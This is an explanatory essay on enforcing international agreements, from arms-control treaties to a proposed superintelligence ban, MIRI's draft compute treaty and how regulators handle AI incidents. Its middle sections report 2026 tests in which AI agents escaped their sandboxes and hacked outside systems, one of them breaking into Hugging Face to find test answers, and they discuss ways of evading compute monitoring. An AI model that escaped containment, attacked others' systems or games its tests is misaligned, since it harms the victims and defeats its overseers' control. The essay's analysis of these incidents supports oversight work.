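If a shallow treaty is worth b = 10 a year to each party and cheating gains x = 15, two years of retaliation are enough to deter cheating, because they cost the cheater about 18.5. A deeper treaty might double b to 20 but raise x to 100, and deterrence would then require six years of retaliation. If x were above 380, even permanent retaliation would be too weak, because all future cooperation is worth only 19 times b. In the tariff model that Downs and colleagues use, both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Two periods of punishment can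 support a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The history fits fairly well. The SALT II agreement of 1979 between the United States and the Soviet Union required little enforcement, but it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Economists quoted by Downs and colleagues found that the Montreal Protocol mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. As trade rules became stricter, their enforcement became stronger. Under the system before the WTO, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members had authorized retaliation only once. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

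The nuclear arms cuts agreed at the end of the Cold War are an awkward case for this theory, because they were deep and had little enforcement behind them. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have departed less than they seem to from what would have happened anyway. That is plausible, but depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the treaty.

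A treaty's depth also depends on what governments believe. Two governments would give up little by banning a weapon that both expected to kill its owner, but a great deal if each expected the weapon to win it a war.

### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official text and receive other countries' ratifications, but it was expanding its own germ weapons program during the same years. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The network employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax,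 plague and smallpox until the early 1990s.

The convention gives nobody the right to inspect anything. A country that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The army ran this laboratory separately from Biopreparat. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980 but could not disprove it, and in the late 1980s Soviet doctors persuaded several American scientists that it was plausible.

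Proof came from people rather than instruments. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. Britain and the United States raised it privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to weaken him. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. American scientists who then visited the city found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

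An inspection clause would probably have settled the argument over Sverdlovsk much sooner, because outside doctors could have examined the bodies and mapped the cases in 1979. It might have done less against Biopreparat's factories, since the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, citing a similar problem as well as risks to commercial and military secrets.

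The treaty also required much more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the United States had little left to give up. The Soviet Union had to give up a program that its military wanted, and nobody could check whether it did.

### Iraq and North Korea under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Until 1991, inspectors in Iraq checked only the material and sites that Iraq declared. They found nothing wrong while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a complex they regularly visited. Chayes and Chayes note that the program bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments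 should have been among the best able to stop such exports.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required the country to give up its nuclear program and gave inspectors new powers to visit undeclared sites and destroy equipment. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them while under sanctions and the threat of bombing, but by 1998 the IAEA had dismantled the program, as far as it could tell. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives its inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

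Inspection did not protect Iraq from attack. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, arguing in part that Iraq was rebuilding one. American investigators later confirmed that it was not. A government that expects an attack whether or not it complies has less reason to admit inspectors.

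North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Chayes and Chayes, writing soon afterward, took this as an example of pressure working. The inspectors then found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The following year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

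North Korea tested a weapon almost 21 years after joining the treaty. Not all of that delay was due to the treaty, because North Korea also had to build reactors and learn to design a bomb. But inspectors working under the treaty found the discrepancy that led to the freeze, which stopped plutonium production for about eight years.

Iraq and North Korea differed mainly in what others could do to them. Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council could block its oil sales. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and a neighbor, China, that did not want it to collapse. In the 1970s, the United States had pressured South Korea and Taiwan into dropping plans for plants that could have extracted plutonium. Both depended on the United States for protection, so the threat of losing its support was serious. The treaty has restrained countries much better when they needed something from its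 supporters.

### Should states ban superintelligence by force?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants states to enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that it would kill everyone, wherever it was built. So, he argues, a ban in one country would protect nobody. Stopping one company wouldn't protect anyone either, because others would buy the chips and hire the staff. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only slightly delay the same outcome.

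He wrote the essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Much of it argues that such attacks would not stop AI and that they turn the public against people who want it stopped. He thinks lawful force is different because people can learn the rules in advance and avoid it. He argues that states should agree on a ban, say plainly how they will enforce it, and hope they never have to. If North Korea built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, for instance, he thinks other powers should demand that it shut the site down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He thinks a nuclear response is unlikely and would accept the risk.

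One critic replied that international law cannot do what Yudkowsky asks of it, because powerful states ignore it when their interests diverge. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded anyway. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, shows that a determined government can break a ban on a huge scale for years.

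Commenters answered that Ukraine had received a great deal of military aid, and that few people saw its defeat as a threat to all of humanity. They added that countries enforce many of their own laws badly without giving up on law. These answers are reasonable, but both of the critic's examples have a simpler explanation. The 1994 agreement did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, and the convention on biological weapons had no inspectors. The examples are evidence against unenforced promises, whereas Yudkowsky insists that the AI treaty must be "the actually-enforced sort".

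The critic's stronger argument is that a treaty cannot enforce itself. Its members have to be willing to carry out the airstrikes, and governments often make extreme threats and then settle for a partial retreat that they call a success. A violator with nuclear weapons has good reason to doubt the threat.

Incentives are another problem. American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, but many people expect whoever builds superintelligence first to win decisively. That expectation makes x enormous in the calculation above. Retaliation may also be pointless, because such a winner would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Yudkowsky and the critic agree that everyone would probably lose, but the critic says governments act on what they believe. One commenter thought the treaty would fail even earlier, because the leading American companies and the US government think they are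 ahead and don't want to sign.

Leaders' beliefs can change, but another commenter observed that governments banned earlier dangers only after seeing the damage or coming close to disaster. The first nuclear test ban, for example, followed the Cuban missile crisis. Yudkowsky thinks waiting for such evidence could be fatal, so the case for a treaty depends on persuading leaders before a disaster. If they were persuaded, the treaty would be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense and much easier to enforce. Otherwise, it would be one of the deepest ever attempted.

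The critic also fears that a leaky ban would be worse than none, because careful companies would stop while secretive governments carried on. Biopreparat makes this a serious worry. A commenter replied that a government starting from behind would still have to recruit scientists and gather chips secretly, which could take a decade. How long it would take depends mostly on how well others can track the chips.

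### Whose force is lawful?

Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force assumes states that follow their own rules. A commenter from Russia, where vague laws let officials prosecute almost anyone, asked how law could prevent extinction in countries without the rule of law. But the commenter also noted that technology companies obeyed when the Russian government ordered them to block customers who used VPNs, which hide what people do online. So a ruler convinced that superintelligence would kill him might enforce a ban on it quite effectively.

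That is true, but the ban would last only as long as the ruler wanted it. Compliance would also be harder to check. Pasechnik had to flee to Britain before he could safely describe Biopreparat, and scientists in a country without independent courts would take a similar risk if they spoke to inspectors.

Another commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but denied that only states can provide it. The commenter argued that Parliament's force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament upheld norms that the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state. States can also be unpredictably violent. The point is sound, but it gives little support to a lone attacker, who doesn't represent an organized body or follow rules that others have agreed to.

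On Kleinfeld's test, a government's airstrike enforces law only if a legal rule authorizes it. Countries could consent to such a rule by signing a treaty, but the rule would not bind a country that stayed out, because international law binds states only with their consent, as Chayes and Chayes note. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authority, and it overrides other treaties. A strike on a non-signatory's data center would therefore need the Council's approval or a very broad reading of self-defense.

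### MIRI's draft treaty

Yudkowsky says MIRI's draft treaty would put the expensive chips used to train and run large AI models in a limited number of data centers, where they would operate only under international supervision. Under the full draft, which MIRI researchers published in 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

Its central rule would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model from 2022, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory so that none could disappear on the way to a customer. Like checking tankers for double hulls, this means inspecting equipment because the conduct itself is hard to observe. A dangerous training run leaves few traces outside the building where it happens, but the equipment it needs is expensive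 and only a few companies can make it.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. At the lower speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so clusters too small to declare pose little danger on their own. A hidden cluster of 1,600 could reach it in under three weeks.

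These limits would become weaker as researchers learned to train models more efficiently. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, after four years a training run at the limit could match one that uses about 80 times as much computing today. The draft therefore allows for lower limits later, and bans research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. The research ban is the part most like the Biological Weapons Convention, because a few people could break it without a special building. To find them, inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence from member states.

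Under the draft treaty, a party that suspected a hidden site could pass on its evidence and ask for a short-notice inspection. This would fill the gap that Iraq exploited before 1991, when inspectors saw only what it had declared. A country that refused could face trade restrictions, frozen assets and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, the treaty would let parties sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy a facility by military force, including in countries that had not signed.

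### What inspectors could see and what they would miss

Large data centers are hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100s use roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is about as much as a small city. They also need power lines and cooling systems that satellites can see. But 1,600 chips, enough to break the draft's limit in weeks, use only about 2 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. To catch a site that small, inspectors would have to notice that chips were missing rather than spot the building. This is difficult for chips sold before tracking began, since nobody has a complete list of where they are.

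In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues study how states could check one another's use of thousands of advanced chips without exposing secrets. They describe six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. A cheater would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but much of the hardware still needs development, and the parties would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

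All of this works best for chips that inspectors already know about. Yudkowsky's critic argued that a government could evade inspectors by spreading a training run across ordinary servers in many places, which satellites could not detect. A commenter doubted this, because training normally needs very fast connections between chips, and asked what share of the world's ordinary processors such a run would take.

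A 2024 experiment gives each side some support. The company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on machines spread across three continents and connected by the internet. Distance therefore did not prevent training. But the run used advanced chips rather than ordinary processors, and it took about 6 × 10²² calculations, well below the level at which the draft's ban would apply.

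Counting chips will not reveal who has a copy of a trained model, because its parameters fit on a few storage drives. Limits on chips would still restrict how many copies a government could run at once, but a ban that began after somebody had trained a dangerous model would be much harder to enforce.

Detection also has to come early enough for someone to respond. The draft's threat of airstrikes is believable against a weak country, but hardly against the United States or China, the two countries meant to lead the coalition. If either cheated, the other's main option would be to resume its own AI development. Suppose a secret program needed 18 months to gain a decisive lead. If the other side discovered the program after 3 months, it would have 15 months to catch up or negotiate, and the cheater would have gained little. But if the other side took 17 months to discover it, retaliation would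 come too late to deter cheating.

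## The bodies that enforce AI rules today

No treaty limits how capable AI systems may be, so for now enforcement falls to individual governments and the European Union. The EU has detailed rules and a small office to enforce them. California has narrower rules with low penalties. The US federal government has made a company withdraw two models without publishing any rule the company had broken. A good way to judge what each enforcer can do is to look at a series of break-ins that AI models carried out during tests, which came to light in the summer of 2026.

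### The break-ins

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its most advanced models could exploit software flaws. It meant the test to run in a closed environment, but according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, an agent found an unknown flaw in a server that stores copies of software packages and used it to reach the internet. The agent then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack. The agent obtained some internal datasets and login credentials, according to a *Washington Post* report that natoaktual.cz published in Czech.

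Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it before knowing who was responsible. Its co-founder Clement Delangue wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own.

Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the models connected to the internet. The models used simple methods to get in, such as exploiting weak passwords.

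No regulator detected any of the four break-ins. A technically skilled victim noticed one, and Anthropic found the other three in its own records. If OpenAI's agent had attacked a company with poorer logs, OpenAI might have been the only party able to find out.

### What the EU's AI Office can do

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models, which the act calls models with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Providers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

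The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce these duties, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. For the first year it could only ask for cooperation. On August 2, 2026, it gained powers to compel. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how they escalate:

1. The office can demand documents and information from a developer.
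2. If the answers are insufficient, or its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model. It can require access for this, including to source code, and appoint outside experts.
3. It can require the developer to comply or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the rules, ignoring a demand for information, or refusing access. A developer can end a case by promising to change its conduct, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

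One institution therefore investigates, judges and penalizes, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its decisions. The American EPA, by contrast, depends on another department to file its lawsuits. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

The office has also opened channels for reporting violations, but they have gaps. Engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge can write anonymously through a secure inbox. Members of the public must identify themselves, and their complaints cannot concern the duties on general-purpose models. A separate channel covers those duties, but only companies that build products on someone else's model can use it. So a company hacked by an AI model could not use either complaint channel to report the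 developer's poor risk control unless it also built on that developer's models. It could still write to the office.

The office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Most leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way of complying, but Meta has not. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer demands for information. This saves effort for everyone, but it depends on signatories answering honestly, just as the regulator at Eastchurch depended on the company's reports, which showed no spills.

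### The first requests for information

The office first used its new powers on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, on the weekend of August 29.

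In some requests, the office asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

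OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins before the public learned of them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). They also handed over documents voluntarily. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organizations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek reports that the office sent each company two requests and received the replies on November 24.

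The next step would be formal proceedings. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on December 6. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

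### Do the rules cover a model in testing?

The companies have a serious defense. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The break-ins happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the act covers them at all. (The defense would be weaker for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it.)

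A Commission official answered in October that the office would not apply the rules during testing but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Oddly, under this reading, a developer that tested a dangerous model in a badly secured environment would break no rule until the model got out, and the Commission would then penalize the escape rather than the poor security.

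Bloomberg's sources suggest another reading, in which the break-ins count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the act gives this reading some support, because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. A company could hardly do that without taking care in its tests. But if Article 55 covers everything a developer does while testing, the research exemption protects very little.

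The exception for real-world testing does not settle the matter either, because the act uses that phrase for tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data. The OpenAI agent's accidental escape into the real world fits that description poorly.

OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. The companies could also argue, then, that the Commission cannot fine them for anything they did before August 2. The Commission might reply that it is only enforcing duties they already had, or it might concentrate on what they did afterward.

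The duty to report incidents is also unclear. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In a September case, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The office knew about it and was in contact with the company. But the act requires reports only of "serious" incidents, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act does not fully clarify how serious an incident must be.

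If a court ruled that the act does not cover testing, it would leave a large gap, because developers test their most capable models for weeks or months before anyone outside can use them. The EU's legislators could close that gap by requiring developers to test models above a certain capability under secure conditions, whether or not anything escapes.

### Few staff and a long road to a fine

Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said in July that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. Touzet probably meant the regulation and compliance team, which has 34 of the office's 145 staff, according to a Commission official. The office also has a safety team of 38, whose knowledge of models would be useful in an investigation. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, gives these figures and reports that the Commission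 has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

Touzet argues that an office with so few people should concentrate on the handful of companies that build the most capable models. The August requests were not limited to these companies, because the copyright letters went to more than 30. Reading the replies could occupy much of the compliance team while it prepares cases against two of the richest startups in the world.

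The Commission's record with social media suggests how long those cases may take. Its Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. If it opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, a fine would come around the end of 2028, when the models that attacked Hugging Face would be long out of date.

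An enforcement case can change how companies behave before it ends. Christoph thinks platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings. The same may be happening with AI. The office sent its first requests three weeks after gaining the power to do so, which suggests it is willing to act.

Developers cannot appoint, pay or dismiss the AI Office's staff, so the office is far more independent of them than the evaluators they invite in. It is less independent of politics, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A commissioner who feared new tariffs might delay a case for reasons unrelated to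 the evidence.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

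The act counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior.

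The OpenAI incident seems to fall outside all of the act's categories. OpenAI lost control of an agent, but nobody died or was hurt. Under the act, a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight is a catastrophic risk only if it could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is the closest fit. A lawyer for the state could argue that OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would escape. But the state would also have to show that the agent deceived OpenAI, rather than exploited a flaw that OpenAI had missed, and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

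California could reach such a case another way, because a large developer must follow its published framework. If OpenAI had promised a level of security in its tests that it did not provide, the Attorney General could sue. This rule gives developers a reason to promise little. The act also gives no agency the EU office's power to test models, so the Attorney General would have to find out what happened inside the company without it. If the state won, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

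Employees could supply the missing evidence, but the act's whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and most other staff have to rely on older laws. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, and must report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the act would probably not protect an employee who told METR something the company wanted kept private.

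New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and a permanent office could build expertise that a state's general law enforcement staff are unlikely to have. The Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

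The states also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state that sues a developer may therefore also have to defend its law against the federal government.

### Power without a published rule in Washington

The federal government has no equivalent of the AI Act. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's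 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Export controls let the government require a license before a company supplies a product or technology to foreigners. They usually cover things like weapons parts and advanced chips. A company that sells access to a model over the internet cannot easily keep every foreigner out, so an export restriction can amount to an order to stop selling.

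This is the opposite of the EU's problem. The Commission has published its rules and spent months gathering the evidence it would need to apply them. The Commerce Department went straight to the penalty stage of the enforcement chain, taking two models off the market without having to prove a breach of any AI safety rule, because the federal government had not published one. The courts offer limited help, since Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

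As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Keeping rules secret was one of the failures of Fuller's king. A developer cannot change its conduct to satisfy a test it has not seen. It can only ask officials what they want, which gives it a reason to please them in other ways too. Businesses in Ledeneva's Russia had the same reason to please officials, though their position was worse.

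The government has a reasonable case for acting quickly. According to the *Washington Post* report, it temporarily restricted both companies to stop America's adversaries from misusing their technology, at a time when models had become good at finding security flaws. A legislature might need years to write a rule against such misuse, and a method of attack can't be recalled once it has been copied. Some secrecy also makes sense, because a detailed list of forbidden abilities would reveal to adversaries what the government fears most.

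But the government could keep that list secret and still publish who decides, which dangers can justify an order, how long the order lasts and how a company can appeal. The surveillance court set up in 1978 shows that judges can review secret evidence, even if they hear mostly one side. Without any of this, outsiders can't tell whether officials withdrew a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had annoyed them. That is a risk whatever the officials' motive was in June.

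The federal system would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face because its framework covers models that are about to be released, and OpenAI's agent escaped during an internal test. Soares reports that after the attack, members of Congress proposed that developers have a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. A kill switch could limit the damage once somebody noticed an escape, but it would not help anyone notice sooner.

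### The case against stronger enforcers

Critics of regulation can cite *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store by the economists Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel. The economists estimated that the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps would have been worthless or intrusive, but users would have liked others. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to a small number of very large models, whose developers can afford lawyers, so the study is more relevant to the act's duties on ordinary models and to any law that lowers the size at which the heaviest duties begin.

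Stronger enforcement could also discourage the tests that reveal danger. OpenAI was running its test to learn how well its models could hack. If every such test created a legal risk, a cautious company might run fewer tests and know less about the models it was about to sell. A law that required secure test conditions and protected companies that met them would avoid much of this problem.

Companies could also stop looking for their own mistakes. Anthropic searched 140,000 runs and published what it found, and is now likely to be investigated as a result. Suppose a developer that reports an incident has a 50 percent chance of being fined, while one that hides it has a 10 percent chance of being found out and fined. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the fine for hiding an incident is more than five times the fine for a reported one. The Commission already handles this problem in price-fixing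 cases by waiving the fine for the first company to confess. It could do something similar for AI incidents, though not for a company that keeps reporting the same avoidable failure.

Enforcers also make expensive errors. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for using rebates to exclude a competitor. The EU's courts annulled the fine because the Commission's economic analysis was inadequate, but the final judgment came only in 2024. An office judging whether a company reasonably handled the risk of a new kind of AI has even less settled science to rely on. More staff would probably reduce such errors. If each of the 38 proposed posts cost €150,000 a year, together they would cost under €6 million a year, far less than a single large fine. Skilled people are harder to find than the money, because AI companies pay far more than the Commission can.

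Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, because better funding and wider powers make it worse. If an agency can withdraw any model, a government could use that agency to punish a developer for refusing a contract or criticizing a minister. Clear rules, published reasons and an appeal to a court would make such misuse harder to hide, and would also help against misplaced leniency. If the Commission drops its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it might have concluded that the research exemption protects them, or it might have feared American tariffs. Outsiders could judge which was more likely only if the Commission published its reasons for closing a case as fully as its reasons for a fine.

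## Governments that use AI, and the officials it replaces

AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly restrain the companies that build models. A government that uses AI is harder to restrain, because it employs many of the people who would have to enforce any limit on it. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's terms of use placed two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models, and the military wanted them removed.

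### Two exclusions in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions technically and could not directly see how the military used its models. It would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

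In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

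On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or the department might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the exclusions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3. As of September, no other American company had received one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

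### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given the company a hearing first. She also found that the statute in her case did not apply to Anthropic, because it covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

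After Trump and Hegseth made their announcements, an official wrote a four-page memo giving the government's reasons. The official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. On March 4, a day after the designation, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a threat. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

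The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the ban, giving more weight to the military's choice of AI during an active conflict than to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the ban by two votes to one under the other statute, a 2018 law on federal purchasing.

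That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also found that a contract dispute had caused the ban, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

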